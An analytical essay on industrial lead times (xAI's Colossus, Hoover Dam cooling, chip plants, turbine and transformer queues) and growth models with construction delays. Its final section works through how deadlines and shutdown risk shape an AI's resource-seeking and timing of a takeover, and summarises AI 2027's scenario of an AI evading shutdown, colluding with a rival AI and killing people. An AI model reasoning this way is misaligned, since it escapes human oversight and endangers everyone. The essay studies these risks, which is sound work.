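In September 2024, Elon Musk announced that his AI company xAI had switched on Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips in Memphis, and that this had taken 122 days. Fortune (2024) reports that xAI did not select the site until June. The 122 days must have begun in early May, so either the count started before xAI chose the site or xAI chose it earlier than Fortune reported.

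NVIDIA, which made the chips, gives the same 122 days and adds that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Both figures come from companies with an interest in looking fast. But Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that other large training clusters took around 15 months, so xAI's was probably faster to build.

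xAI saved time by moving into a closed Electrolux appliance factory, which already had walls and a roof. Utilities had indicated that it would take years to bring the first chips online, so the company brought in mobile gas generators, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. The chips were also a finished product that NVIDIA was already making in large numbers.

Electrical work may have gone much faster than usual too. *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, by Introl, says that xAI completed a 150-megawatt substation in 97 days instead of the usual two and a half years. The figure needs better confirmation because Introl is a contractor writing on its own blog. If it is right, most of the time a substation usually takes can be cut.

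xAI saved some time by not waiting for permits, which people living nearby may reasonably object to. Environmental groups objected that it was running dozens of gas turbines in Memphis. The county granted a permit for 15 of them in July 2025, ten months after Colossus began running, according to Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility gets halfway to Elon Musk's 1-gigawatt*. For its second site, Colossus 2, xAI bought a former power plant across the border in Mississippi, where regulators let it run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit, according to SemiAnalysis.

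Colossus 2 reached about 200 megawatts in six months, and Bisnow reported in 2025 that it could reach a gigawatt three months later. That proved too optimistic, at least for cooling. An Epoch AI account updated in August 2026 still expected the site to add about 540 megawatts of cooling for a total of about 1,390, which implies that about 850 were in place. Other builders can copy xAI's methods only while they can find empty factories, disused power plants and spare generators.

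### The pipes in Hoover Dam

Builders can sometimes shorten even a physical wait. Concrete gives off heat as it hardens and shrinks as it cools. According to NRMCA, the American ready-mixed concrete association, engineers calculated that if they built Hoover Dam in a single continuous pour, the concrete would take 125 years to cool and the stresses would crack it.

Starting in June 1933, crews instead poured the dam in separate blocks up to 50 feet square and 5 feet high. They ran river water, then ice-cold water from a refrigeration plant, through one-inch steel pipes in each block. Once a block had stopped shrinking, they filled its pipes with grout. They poured the last of the dam's concrete in 1935.

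This worked so well because the time heat takes to spread through a solid rises with the square of the distance. If the heat has to travel 3 feet to a pipe instead of 300 feet to the surface, the wait falls by a factor of 10,000, from 125 years to less than five days. Real blocks took longer because each thin pipe cools only the concrete around it and the water warms up as it flows.

The engineers used cooling pipes to shorten the distance heat had to travel through the concrete, without changing how fast concrete conducts it. This took extra work. The pipes totaled 662 miles, according to Boulder City Magazine, and a July 1933 photograph in a history by Rogers shows an 8-foot gap that crews left through the middle of the dam to reach them. The 125 years was therefore the minimum for one method of building a dam, which the engineers never intended to use.

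### Chip plants in late 2026

Making chips involves several waits, one after another. A company has to build the plant, install the machines, and adjust the process until enough of the chips work. After that, each wafer (the silicon disc that carries the chips) takes months to process.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, has finished building its second factory in Arizona and plans to start volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026) reports that workers are now bringing in and installing the machines. On that schedule, volume production would start at least nine months after the building was finished.

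TSMC said in December 2022 that it had started work on this factory, so the whole project will have taken more than four and a half years. The company plans to build much faster in Taiwan. It has decided to build another factory in Tainan and start commercial production there in the first half of 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). That is less than 21 months after the October 2026 announcement.

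The comparison between Tainan and Arizona is imperfect, because TSMC may already have prepared the Tainan site, its plan there could slip, and it chose how quickly to equip the Arizona plant. But the physics of chipmaking is the same in both places. Tainan has experienced crews and suppliers nearby, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, complained in 2025 that getting permits took far longer in Arizona than in Taiwan. Much of the difference could therefore probably be removed, though training enough people might take years.

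Musk is planning his own chip plant, Terafab. According to Observer, he hopes to have a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, but he acknowledges considerable uncertainty. Even on this schedule, volume production would start more than a year after the first test chip.

Part of that time goes into raising the *yield*, the share of chips that work. An advanced wafer typically takes about three months to pass through more than a thousand steps. If engineers had to see finished chips before making each change, they could complete only about four rounds of improvement a year. They save time by starting new batches every day and testing some structures partway through, but they must still wait the full three months to find a fault that appears only in the finished chip.

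TSMC began volume production of chips with its newest process, 2-nanometre, in late 2025. These chips rose from 3 per cent of the company's sales in the second quarter of 2026 to 8 per cent in the third, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The company expects to more than double its capacity for them in 2027.

Machines work on a wafer for only part of its three months in the plant, and for much of the rest it waits for a machine to become free. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time an item spends at a machine is

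time at the machine = processing time / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. If a machine is busy 80 per cent of the time, a one-hour step takes five hours on average, including the wait. At 95 per cent it takes 20 hours. Real plants do much better than this, because batches arrive more regularly than the model assumes, but waits still grow as machines get busier.

The machines are extremely expensive, so owners keep them busy. A plant that left more of them idle would finish each wafer sooner but produce fewer wafers for the same money. Managers can send an urgent batch to the front of every queue, which might halve its total time, but they cannot do this for every batch.

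Reusing machines can be faster than building a new plant. NOWnews reports that TSMC is converting some equipment from an older process to make more advanced chips. But finished chips also need packaging, which connects processors to memory, and TSMC still cannot meet demand for it despite adding a lot of capacity every year.

Memory chip makers have to build similar plants. The American company Micron broke ground on one in Idaho in September 2022 and said in December 2025 that it expected the first wafers in mid-2027. That would be nearly five years after groundbreaking, close to TSMC's time in Arizona.

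### Gas turbines

A power company that orders a large gas turbine today will spend most of the wait in a queue. By July 2026, the American manufacturer GE Vernova had orders and reservations for 116 gigawatts of turbines and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

The length of a queue like this follows from simple arithmetic:

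wait = orders ahead / output per year

If 116 gigawatts fill GE Vernova's schedule until some time in 2031, the company must be planning to deliver about 25 gigawatts a year. It expects to have at least 130 gigawatts under contract by the end of 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger* (2026). ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) reports that this is 83 gigawatts more than at the start of 2025. At 25 gigawatts a year, the queue would have grown from less than two years to more than five, even though turbines took no longer to make.

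Buyers have responded by offering more money. ServerNews reports that the average price per kilowatt in GE Vernova's 2026 orders will probably be almost 50 per cent higher than in 2025. A customer who outbids another may get a turbine sooner, but this only changes which of them waits. Total deliveries rise only when manufacturers expand their factories or produce more in the ones they have.

GE Vernova's finance chief attributes part of the company's higher profit margin to good prices and discipline in accepting orders. Manufacturers have reason to be cautious about adding capacity, because an earlier American boom in gas power collapsed in the early 2000s and left the industry with too much of it. If a factory takes two years to build, customers may have stopped ordering by the time it opens.

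Suppose a turbine manufacturer with 130 gigawatts on order decides to double its output from 25 gigawatts a year to 50, and the expansion takes two years. It delivers 50 gigawatts during those two years and the other 80 in the next 1.6, so the last customer waits 3.6 years instead of 5.2. The manufacturer might expand sooner if someone guaranteed to buy the extra turbines, as governments did for COVID-19 vaccines when they ordered them before anyone knew whether they worked.

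### Transformers and grid connections

Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between power plants, long-distance lines and customers, have a similar problem. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a transformer, or about two and a half years. Factories have to wind the coils largely by hand, dry the insulation in ovens and test each finished unit. This work takes months, so most of the wait is a queue. Training more winders and building more factories would shorten the queue, but adding workers would not make the insulation dry faster.

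Solid-state transformers, which replace much of the heavy iron and copper with electronics, might also help. ServerNews reports that a large cloud company has ordered a 6-megawatt unit from GE Vernova. But 6 megawatts is less than 1 per cent of what a one-gigawatt data centre needs, so it is too early to expect much from the technology.

Connecting to the grid requires permission as well as construction. Cleanview reports waits of more than five years in Virginia and in PJM, the largest American grid, which covers much of the eastern US. Grid operators have to study whether each large new customer would overload the network, and the customer may then have to wait for new lines and substations. Building a line can take a year or two, but agreeing on its route with landowners and officials often takes longer.

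Money does not solve power shortages quickly, even for a very rich customer. Mathews (2025) reports in *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk’s lofty* that when xAI wanted to expand Colossus, the head of the Memphis utility warned that it might not be able to supply the power. Some parts of the United States now have temporary bans on new data centres, according to dpa-AFX.

### Where money is waiting for capacity

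The table separates the sources of delay for each kind of project. The waits are recent examples measured from different starting points, so they cannot be added together.

| Project | Recent wait | Physical process | Queue | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip plant | Less than 2 years (planned, Tainan) to nearly 5 (Arizona) | Construction, installing machines, raising the yield | Machines and skilled crews | Building permits, slower in Arizona |
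| One wafer | About 3 months | More than a thousand steps | Busy machines, then packaging | None |
| Large gas turbine | Until about 2031 | Casting, machining, assembly and testing | Over 100 gigawatts of earlier orders | Air permits to run it |
| Large transformer | About 2.5 years (2025) | Winding, drying and testing | Too few factories and winders | Little |
| Grid connection | More than 5 years in Virginia and PJM | Lines and substations | Studies of earlier requests | Routes and approvals |
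| Large data centre | 4 to 15 months, if power is available | Building, cooling and wiring | Chips and power equipment | Planning and air permits |

TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026. In October, it raised its forecast for the year's sales growth to 44 per cent but left the spending plan unchanged. A bigger budget would have added hardly any chips in 2026, because new factories would not have started production before the year ended.

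Spending on data centres can outgrow the supply of everything that goes into them. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 will cost $58 billion at its full planned size, almost as much as TSMC is investing worldwide this year. If several companies want such sites at once, they will compete for the same turbines and chips. TSMC's managers evidently see this danger, since NOWnews reports that they sent a team to the United States to check cloud companies' progress on their data centres and whether the sites would have enough power.

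The grid connection is often the step that determines how soon a data centre can open. Suppose a company can put up the building in 12 months, get the chips in 15 and connect the site to the grid in 60, with all three starting today. If robots put up the building in three months, the data centre would still open in month 60. If the company had its own generators running after six months, it could open in month 15, when the chips arrive, but faster construction would still not make the opening any earlier.

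Very capable AI could find such substitutes, design factories that need fewer scarce parts, coordinate suppliers, and keep crews working through the night. But where the main problem is a queue, someone has to add capacity, which also takes time. A turbine manufacturer that wants a new foundry, for example, may have to wait for furnaces and cranes, whose makers have queues too.

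## What a fixed delay does to the growth of an economy

Delays slow an economy's growth, sometimes a great deal, but the economy can still double several times in the time people need to build its slowest factory or mine.

### Eight times as many mines

*The Industrial Explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) is a rough research note on how fast robots could build more robots and factories once they can do all physical work. A reader objected in the comments that mines take too long to open. A typical mine needs more than a decade of exploration and study, then 1.8 years of planning and permits, then 2.6 years of construction and setting up production.

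One of the authors replied that even if a mine takes three years to build, robots can still double in number every year, provided the number of mines grows eightfold every three years. Builders would have to plan for the economy three years ahead. If 100 mines supply today's economy, it will need 800 in three years, so 700 must already be under construction.

This requires the economy to have seven unfinished mines for every working one. The author thought the economy could afford them because mines cost much less than the rest of industry's physical capital. The reader also asked who would finance so many mines at the high interest rates of a booming economy, and the author accepted that borrowing at those rates would raise costs. The plan also requires builders to start early. If nobody has begun extra mines when the boom starts, the economy has to manage with the existing ones for three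 years.

### A growth formula with a delay

Economists call this kind of delay *time to build*, after a 1982 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, "Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations". Earlier models had included construction delays, but Kydland and Prescott's became the standard starting point. They wanted to explain booms and recessions, but the following illustration applies the same idea to long-run growth.

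Imagine an economy that puts all its output into new capital, such as factories and robots. Each unit of working capital produces r units of new capital a year, and new capital starts work L years later. Builders therefore began today's new factories L years ago, when the economy was smaller. If the economy grows at a steady rate g, it was then e^(−gL) times its present size, so

g = r × e^(−gL)

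The growth rate, g, appears on both sides of the equation because a given delay slows growth more when the economy is growing faster. The economy's *doubling time* is 0.693/g. The table uses r = 0.79, which comes from a model of American industry described below.

| Delay | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 14 months |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months |
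| 2 years | 0.37 | 22 months |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 35 months |

With a five-year delay, the economy still doubles in less than three years. But even a two-year delay leaves more than half of its capital unfinished at any moment.

Every new factory goes through these delays, and a three-year delay lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.31 for as long as new factories face it. If regulators instead hold up only the first robot factories for three years, everything happens three years later, but growth is then as fast as it would have been.

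Fruit flies show the same effect. According to *The Industrial Explosion*, a fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. If half of these become females, r is 50 a day and L is seven days, and the formula gives a doubling time of about 1.1 days. Without the seven-day wait, the doubling time would be 20 minutes. Even with the wait, the population still doubles about six times in the time one egg takes to mature.

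### When better machines stop helping much

Delays matter more as capital becomes more productive. The next table compares growth with no delay and with a one-year delay.

| r | Doubling time without delay | Growth rate with a one-year delay | Doubling time with a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 10.5 months | 0.49 | 17 months |
| 7.9 | 32 days | 1.6 | 5.2 months |
| 79 | 3.2 days | 3.2 | 2.6 months |

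Making capital ten times as productive raises growth only about 3.3 times, from 0.49 to 1.6. Another tenfold improvement merely doubles it.

A very productive economy gains more from building faster than from building better machines. With a one-year delay and r = 7.9, doubling r raises the growth rate from 1.6 to 2.0, while halving the delay raises it to 2.4. At r = 0.79, doubling r has the larger effect, raising growth from 0.49 to 0.75, compared with 0.59 from halving the delay.

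A fixed delay does not strictly cap the growth rate, but doubling many times within one delay would soon require implausibly large investments. An economy that doubled every two weeks, with a one-year delay on all its capital, would double 26 times before a new factory opened. Builders would have to start factories for an economy about 70 million times as large as the one paying for them.

### Binder's estimate from American industry

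The figure of 0.79 comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work and nobody invented anything else. He uses US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and data on the buildings and machines each industry uses and how fast they wear out.

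If x is a list of every industry's output, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Ax stands for the goods that industries use up, such as the steel in cars, and Dx for the goods that replace worn-out capital. Bx is the capital needed to produce x, so gBx is the new capital needed each year for everything to grow at rate g. Nothing is left over for consumers. Binder looks for the mix of industries that makes g as large as possible, using a method from the mathematician John von Neumann.

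At the hours American plants now work, the growth rate is 0.56 a year. It rises to 0.79 at "emergency" utilisation, with plants running day and night but still stopping for maintenance, and to 1.26 if they never stop. These rates account for the cost of robots, at $30,000 each, and of the computers that control them.

An earlier table by Binder shows that growth slows substantially when robots and computing become ten times as expensive. At emergency utilisation, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, so the economy takes about 18 months to double instead of 10 or 11. However, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a summary for general readers, says that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.)

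Binder then adds *construction lags*, periods when capital is tied up in something not yet producing. He uses one lag for structures, such as factory buildings and power lines, and another for all other goods.

| Lag on structures | Growth with no lag on equipment | Growth with a six-month lag on equipment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 6 months | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 0.46 |

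A two-year lag on structures alone lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.49. The simple formula gives a lower figure, 0.37, because it applies the lag to all capital, and structures are only about half of capital by value. When structures and other capital both lag by six months, the calculation with Binder's 398 industries gives 0.58 and the formula gives 0.59, so the formula is a good approximation.

### Why the lag is half the building time

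A lag of six months in this table corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build, if spending is spread evenly over the year. The lag is the average time between using materials and labour and their becoming useful. Foundations laid at the start go unused for the whole year, while machines installed at the end are used almost immediately.

Treating a one-year project as a single six-month wait is accurate enough at these growth rates. At 0.59 a year, this shortcut gives a 34 per cent increase in the effective cost of the capital, compared with 36 per cent when averaging over every month of the project. But the shortcut applies only to construction. If the finished factory waits six months for a grid connection, all of its capital sits idle for that time, and the average lag doubles to a year.

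Binder's central estimate assumes average lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment. He also doubles the capital needed for mining and fossil fuels, to allow for poorer deposits and a costlier energy supply. Under these assumptions, growth at emergency utilisation falls to 0.59 a year, which gives a doubling time of about 1.2 years. The lag for structures corresponds to about a year of construction, close to what many factories take now, so the estimate does not depend on record building speeds.

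The fastest growth depends on people consuming nothing from the growing part of the economy. Binder calculates in his 2026 article that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months.

Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder raises his central estimate of the growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He leaves out offices and other things that only human workers need. He also lets industries use older methods, some from 1947, that need more labour but less machinery, and build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so there is little point in paying for durability.

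For these faster rates, he gives each industry its own lag. He removes all time spent on permits and assumes that robots match the fastest construction on record, but he keeps physical waits, such as the time concrete takes to harden and the months chipmakers need to raise their yields. He leaves out the queues for turbines and transformers. This omission is reasonable for steady growth, in which turbine factories expand along with everything else, but it makes his rates a poor guide to the first few years, when the queues already exist.

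### The first doubling takes longer

Today's economy is poorly suited to expanding its own productive capacity. In the fastest-growing economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery makes up 17 per cent of output and construction almost 20 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent and under 5 per cent in the United States today. To reach those shares, the United States would first have to build the factories that make machines, with few machines to build them.

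Binder modelled this change with 71 industries, keeping people's consumption at its present level. He focuses on electricity and other utilities because every industry needs energy and power plants take a lot of capital. With no lags and full reinvestment, utilities take 2.4 years to double at emergency utilisation. An average six-month lag raises this to 4.1 years, and a one-year lag raises it to 5.6.

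The lag thus adds about three times its own length, probably in part because it recurs at each stage of production. The economy needs more machine-tool factories before it can make much more machinery, and more machinery before it can build many more power plants. Saving more helps little beyond a certain point, because capital-goods industries can expand only so fast. In Binder's model, that point comes when about 70 per cent of output is reinvested.

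Growth speeds up once the mix of industries has changed. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and double again in the next two. He expects the number of robots to rise from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Someone who saw only the first three years could easily conclude that his estimate of long-run growth was wrong.

### Davidson and Hadshar's doubling times

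Forethought arrives at a similar starting speed with much simpler arithmetic. In 2022, American manufacturers produced output worth about half as much as their physical capital. If all that output were new capital, it would take about two years to match the existing stock. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster, which suggests a doubling time of a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar's other method starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Allowing for new factories and the cost of hurrying raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and savings on human planning and design bring it back to about one year. They trust this method less, and their results are not entirely consistent. At the end of the appendix to *The Industrial Explosion*, they put initial doubling times at "a few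 years".

They also write that doubling the number of robots in five months would require building factories in weeks. The reply about mines shows why this is not strictly true. With a one-year delay, the economy could double every five months if r were about 8.8, compared with only 1.7 without a delay. Making capital five times as productive may be no easier than building factories in weeks, but it is another way to reach the same growth rate.

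By one estimate, the number of robots could eventually double in days or weeks. This is based partly on animals, since fruit flies have brains and their numbers double in about a day, while rats can double theirs in about six weeks. In the same analysis, robots also become cheaper as people make more of them. Their number would double an estimated one to five times before they became twice as easy to make, and the growth rate would then double too.

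That last step holds only if delays are negligible or shrink at the same pace. With a fixed one-year delay, making robots twice as easy to build raises growth by about half, from 0.49 to 0.75. To double in weeks, an economy would need very cheap robots and factories that start working within weeks or months. Animal populations that double in weeks do so partly because the animals grow up quickly.

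### How fast physics might allow

Binder has also asked how fast an energy supply could reproduce itself if engineers designed it only for speed. A power system cannot double in less time than it takes to generate the energy needed to build a copy. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, mainly because manufacturers build them to last for decades.

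He sketches panels that are little more than plastic film, thin enough to unroll across the ground and meant to last one year. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would generate as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. Including the factories that make the system and the time needed to build them, he finds that this energy supply could double about every 16 days.

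Most of the remaining waits are short. Refining copper takes about a week, but the system needs little copper. A solar panel installed at sunset produces no power until morning. Transport matters more because each material has to be moved between several stages. Even with a 12-day delay on every journey, his designs could double within about a month.

These are upper limits on one industry, not forecasts for an economy. Binder used an AI model to help design the system and estimate the factories' size, and some of the technology does not yet exist on a large scale. He thinks robots and chips might be slower to reproduce than solar panels because their supply chains are longer and more complicated.

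### Objections to annual doubling

Chips could be a bottleneck because their plants take so long to build. In reply to a comment about this, Binder (posting as djbinder) wrote that chip production needs only a small share of the economy's capital, and that an economy can make up for long lead times by expanding chip production further. He admitted that he hadn't investigated the question in detail, and that one of his larger industry categories might hide a bottleneck.

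His answer is the one about mines again, but a small share of capital can still cost a surprising amount of growth. Suppose 2 per cent of the economy's working capital takes four years to come into use, and the rest has no delay. The growth formula becomes

g × (0.98 + 0.02 × e^(4g)) = 0.79

and growth falls from 0.79 to 0.64. The economy then doubles in 13 months instead of 10 or 11. So a slow but inexpensive industry would not stop the boom, but in this example 2 per cent of the capital removes almost a fifth of the growth rate.

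All of these growth rates also assume that machines can do every job that production needs. The economists Jones and Tonetti stress weak links, tasks that limit output however good machines become at the others. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with all other improvements. So past growth came mostly from giving machines more tasks rather than from improving them at tasks they already did.

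Binder replies that people could move into whatever jobs remained. If humans still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers. At 1.2 years per doubling, that would take a little over five years, and he expects AI to learn the last tasks by then. But his calculation assumes that office workers and shop assistants can all learn the remaining jobs. If those jobs are, for example, maintaining chip-making machines, training people for them would add another delay.

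Forecasts from economists are often far lower. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 1 per cent to American GDP over ten years. Binder objects that Acemoglu essentially assumes AI will not improve beyond its 2023 abilities. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that anyone who predicts slow growth is in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, though he grants that it may not.

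The two forecasts also measure different things. Binder counts physical output, such as steel and electricity, and does not convert it into GDP. If machines became so plentiful that people paid very little for more of them, physical output could double every year while GDP grew much more slowly.

Binder does not calculate how likely the conditions are that his growth rates depend on. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows such an explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder does argue that competition between countries would make a ban hard to maintain, and that slow adoption would postpone the boom by only a few years. He may be right about adoption, because that wait happens only once. But if governments required a year-long safety review of every new factory,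 the wait would recur with each one and keep growth slower for as long as the rule lasted.

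## What extra resources buy an AI when time is fixed

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to acquire resources, because energy, materials and computing power help with most things it might want to do. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves a version of this for a simple model in which extra resources can only widen an agent's choices.

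Their proof shows that the agent is certain to take resources from a place it does not care about only if they let it reach a better outcome than it could without them. In the model, the outcome is the final state of the world, and the time taken to reach it doesn't count. A plan that takes a century therefore ranks equally with one that takes a week if both reach the same final state. If the agent has a deadline and some step has a minimum duration, extra resources may not make a better outcome possible.

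### Thirty tries in eighteen months

Suppose an AI needs a material with some unusual property within 18 months. Each try takes six months, whatever anyone spends on it, and succeeds 10 per cent of the time. (All these numbers are invented.) One laboratory has time for three tries, so its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. Ten laboratories working independently can make 30 tries, which raises the chance to about 96 per cent. In general,

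chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × m)

where p is the chance that one try works, n is the number of laboratories, and m is the number of tries that each can finish before the deadline.

The last column of the table adds a 30 per cent chance that every laboratory relies on the same mistaken theory, in which case none can succeed.

| Laboratories | Tries | Chance if independent | Chance with a possible shared flaw |
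|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 27% | 19% |
| 2 | 6 | 47% | 33% |
| 5 | 15 | 79% | 56% |
| 10 | 30 | 96% | 67% |
| 20 | 60 | 99.8% | 69.9% |

Because the theory may be wrong, no number of laboratories testing it can raise the chance of success above 70 per cent. The AI would do better to split its ten laboratories between two theories. If each has an independent 30 per cent chance of being wrong, the split raises the chance of success from 67 to 80 per cent. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, gives the general rule of dividing resources so that a little more would help equally in every use. But an AI that staffs all ten laboratories with copies of itself may struggle to come up with a second theory, because the copies will tend to share its blind spots.

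If a single try takes 19 months and the deadline is sooner than that, the chance of success by the deadline is zero no matter how many laboratories try. It is also zero if the project has four six-month steps that must be done one after another, because they take 24 months.

With three such steps, the project just fits. If each laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of success at each step, a single laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing all three. Thirty laboratories working on each step in parallel, and sharing any success before the next step begins, have about an 88 per cent chance. Extra resources therefore help a three-step project a great deal, but they can't help a four-step project because it would not finish in time.

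This gives the AI a reason to start long chains of steps first. If it begins the three-step project a day late, it will miss the deadline. It could make up for a late start on independent tries by using more laboratories, because 15 laboratories can make 30 tries in two rounds instead of three.

Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a very capable AI to look for a quicker method. If it cut each step to four months, all four steps would take 16 months and fit within the 18 available. Better judgement would also help where the steps already fit. If it raised the chance of success per try from 10 to 50 per cent, one laboratory would succeed 87.5 per cent of the time, more often than five laboratories do in the table. The zero is certain only if no quicker method exists, or if finding one would take too much of the 18 months.

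A deadline also changes which resources are worth having. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of something that gives back the resources used to make it. But if a panel takes a year to return the energy used to make it, one that starts work with less than a year left won't return that energy by the deadline.

### Goals without a deadline

If the AI has no deadline, even one laboratory will almost certainly succeed eventually, after an average of ten tries over five years. Ten laboratories will need about nine months on average. The extra laboratories save more than four years, but for some goals that saving hardly matters. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, describes an AI that eventually wants to spread through space. According to an estimate in its notes, starting a few years later would shrink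 the region such an AI could ever reach by only "a tiny sliver".

An extremely impatient AI may also have little reason to build a factory that takes a year to open. If each month of waiting halves the value it places on a result, success in 18 months is worth less than four millionths as much to it as success today.

A patient AI may still have to hurry if someone could shut it down or a rival could reach the goal first. Suppose it has an 80 per cent chance of success if it acts now and a 99 per cent chance if it first spends three years strengthening its position. If the risk of being stopped is 2 per cent a year, waiting gives it about a 93 per cent chance overall. At 15 per cent a year, waiting gives it only a 61 per cent chance. The two plans are equally good when the risk is just under 7 per cent a year.

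The threat of shutdown therefore pushes the AI to act earlier, when it is more likely to fail. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that a lower chance of winning also weakens an AI's motive to fight people instead of cooperating with them. For example, if cooperation guarantees the AI half of what a victory would bring, and defeat brings nothing, it should fight if its chance of winning is 96 per cent but not if it is 27 per cent. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent similarly trades only as long as trade brings it more than force would.

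### Buying time that others have already spent

An AI can avoid some waits by acquiring things that other people started earlier. A laboratory can buy mice that are already old, and a company that takes over a five-year drug trial after its fourth year has only one year left to wait.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if money were no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant in the United States can take six to ten months. An AI with 18 months to make robots in America would therefore get none from a new factory, but a converted car plant would leave it 8 to 12 months of production.

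Money could probably buy the car plants. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that OpenAI was already worth more in 2025 than all American carmakers except Tesla combined.

The world as a whole cannot save time like this, because a plant that switches to robots stops making cars. Parts can also run short. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's output of precision reducers, the gear units in robots' joints, could supply about 500,000 humanoid robots a year if none went to other uses. One buyer could outbid the others, but as with gas turbines, that would not increase the supply.

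An AI can copy existing data without taking them away from anyone, but the fifth-year results of a trial in its fourth year do not exist yet.

Seizing a factory may also bring less than buying it. Much of a plant's productivity depends on what the people who run it know, and they may leave or refuse to help. During the Second World War, Ford was producing a bomber an hour at its Willow Run plant three years after the government's request. Alexander attributes this partly to the fact that Ford already knew how to build and staff factories. The American synthetic rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with huge government funding, according to Denain and Rivière.

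### How long the AI waits in *AI 2027*

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, an AI takes over the world. By December 2027, the leading American company has an AI far more capable than people. The AI could plausibly attempt a coup, but decides against it because people might still be able to switch it off. Instead, it gains the trust of officials and takes charge of building factories in special economic zones, where governments waive the usual rules.

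The AI starts by converting existing factories. By the end of 2028, the zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029, the American AI and its Chinese rival secretly agree on a common successor, which removes the danger that either will lose to the other. The successor then waits "unusually long" before it attacks, because more power makes it more certain of winning. In mid-2030, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

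About two and a half years pass between the first realistic chance of a coup and the takeover. Physical lead times account for part of that, but they barely constrain the AI, because it has no deadline and little reason to fear a shutdown. According to the notes, it cares much more about reliability than speed when the coup first becomes possible. If people had been likely to discover its plans within a year, the same construction times would have constrained it far more.

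In the notes, the factory conversion is assumed to run at about five times the wartime pace, a guess described there as reasonable but very uncertain. Alexander describes the assumption as doing in one year what took three in the 1940s, only a threefold speedup, and is sceptical even of that.

Denain and Rivière forecast much slower growth in robot production than *AI 2027* does. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and that more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. The scenario in *AI 2027* reaches 12 million a year two years sooner. The two are not directly comparable, because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the expansion, and the robots in *AI 2027* are of several kinds, some of which may be easier to make than humanoids.

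Existing industry helps an AI most at the start. The notes to *AI 2027* say that trade with the human economy makes a huge difference while the robot economy is young and can still take over old equipment. Later, the robot economy needs more than people can supply, and the AI has to wait for new mines and factories to be built.

### Defences take time to build too

Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the scenario leaves out how fast manufacturing would help defenders. In *My response to AI 2027*, he suggests that a robot economy could also make air filters and other protection against disease locally, without global supply chains. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors and filters by then.

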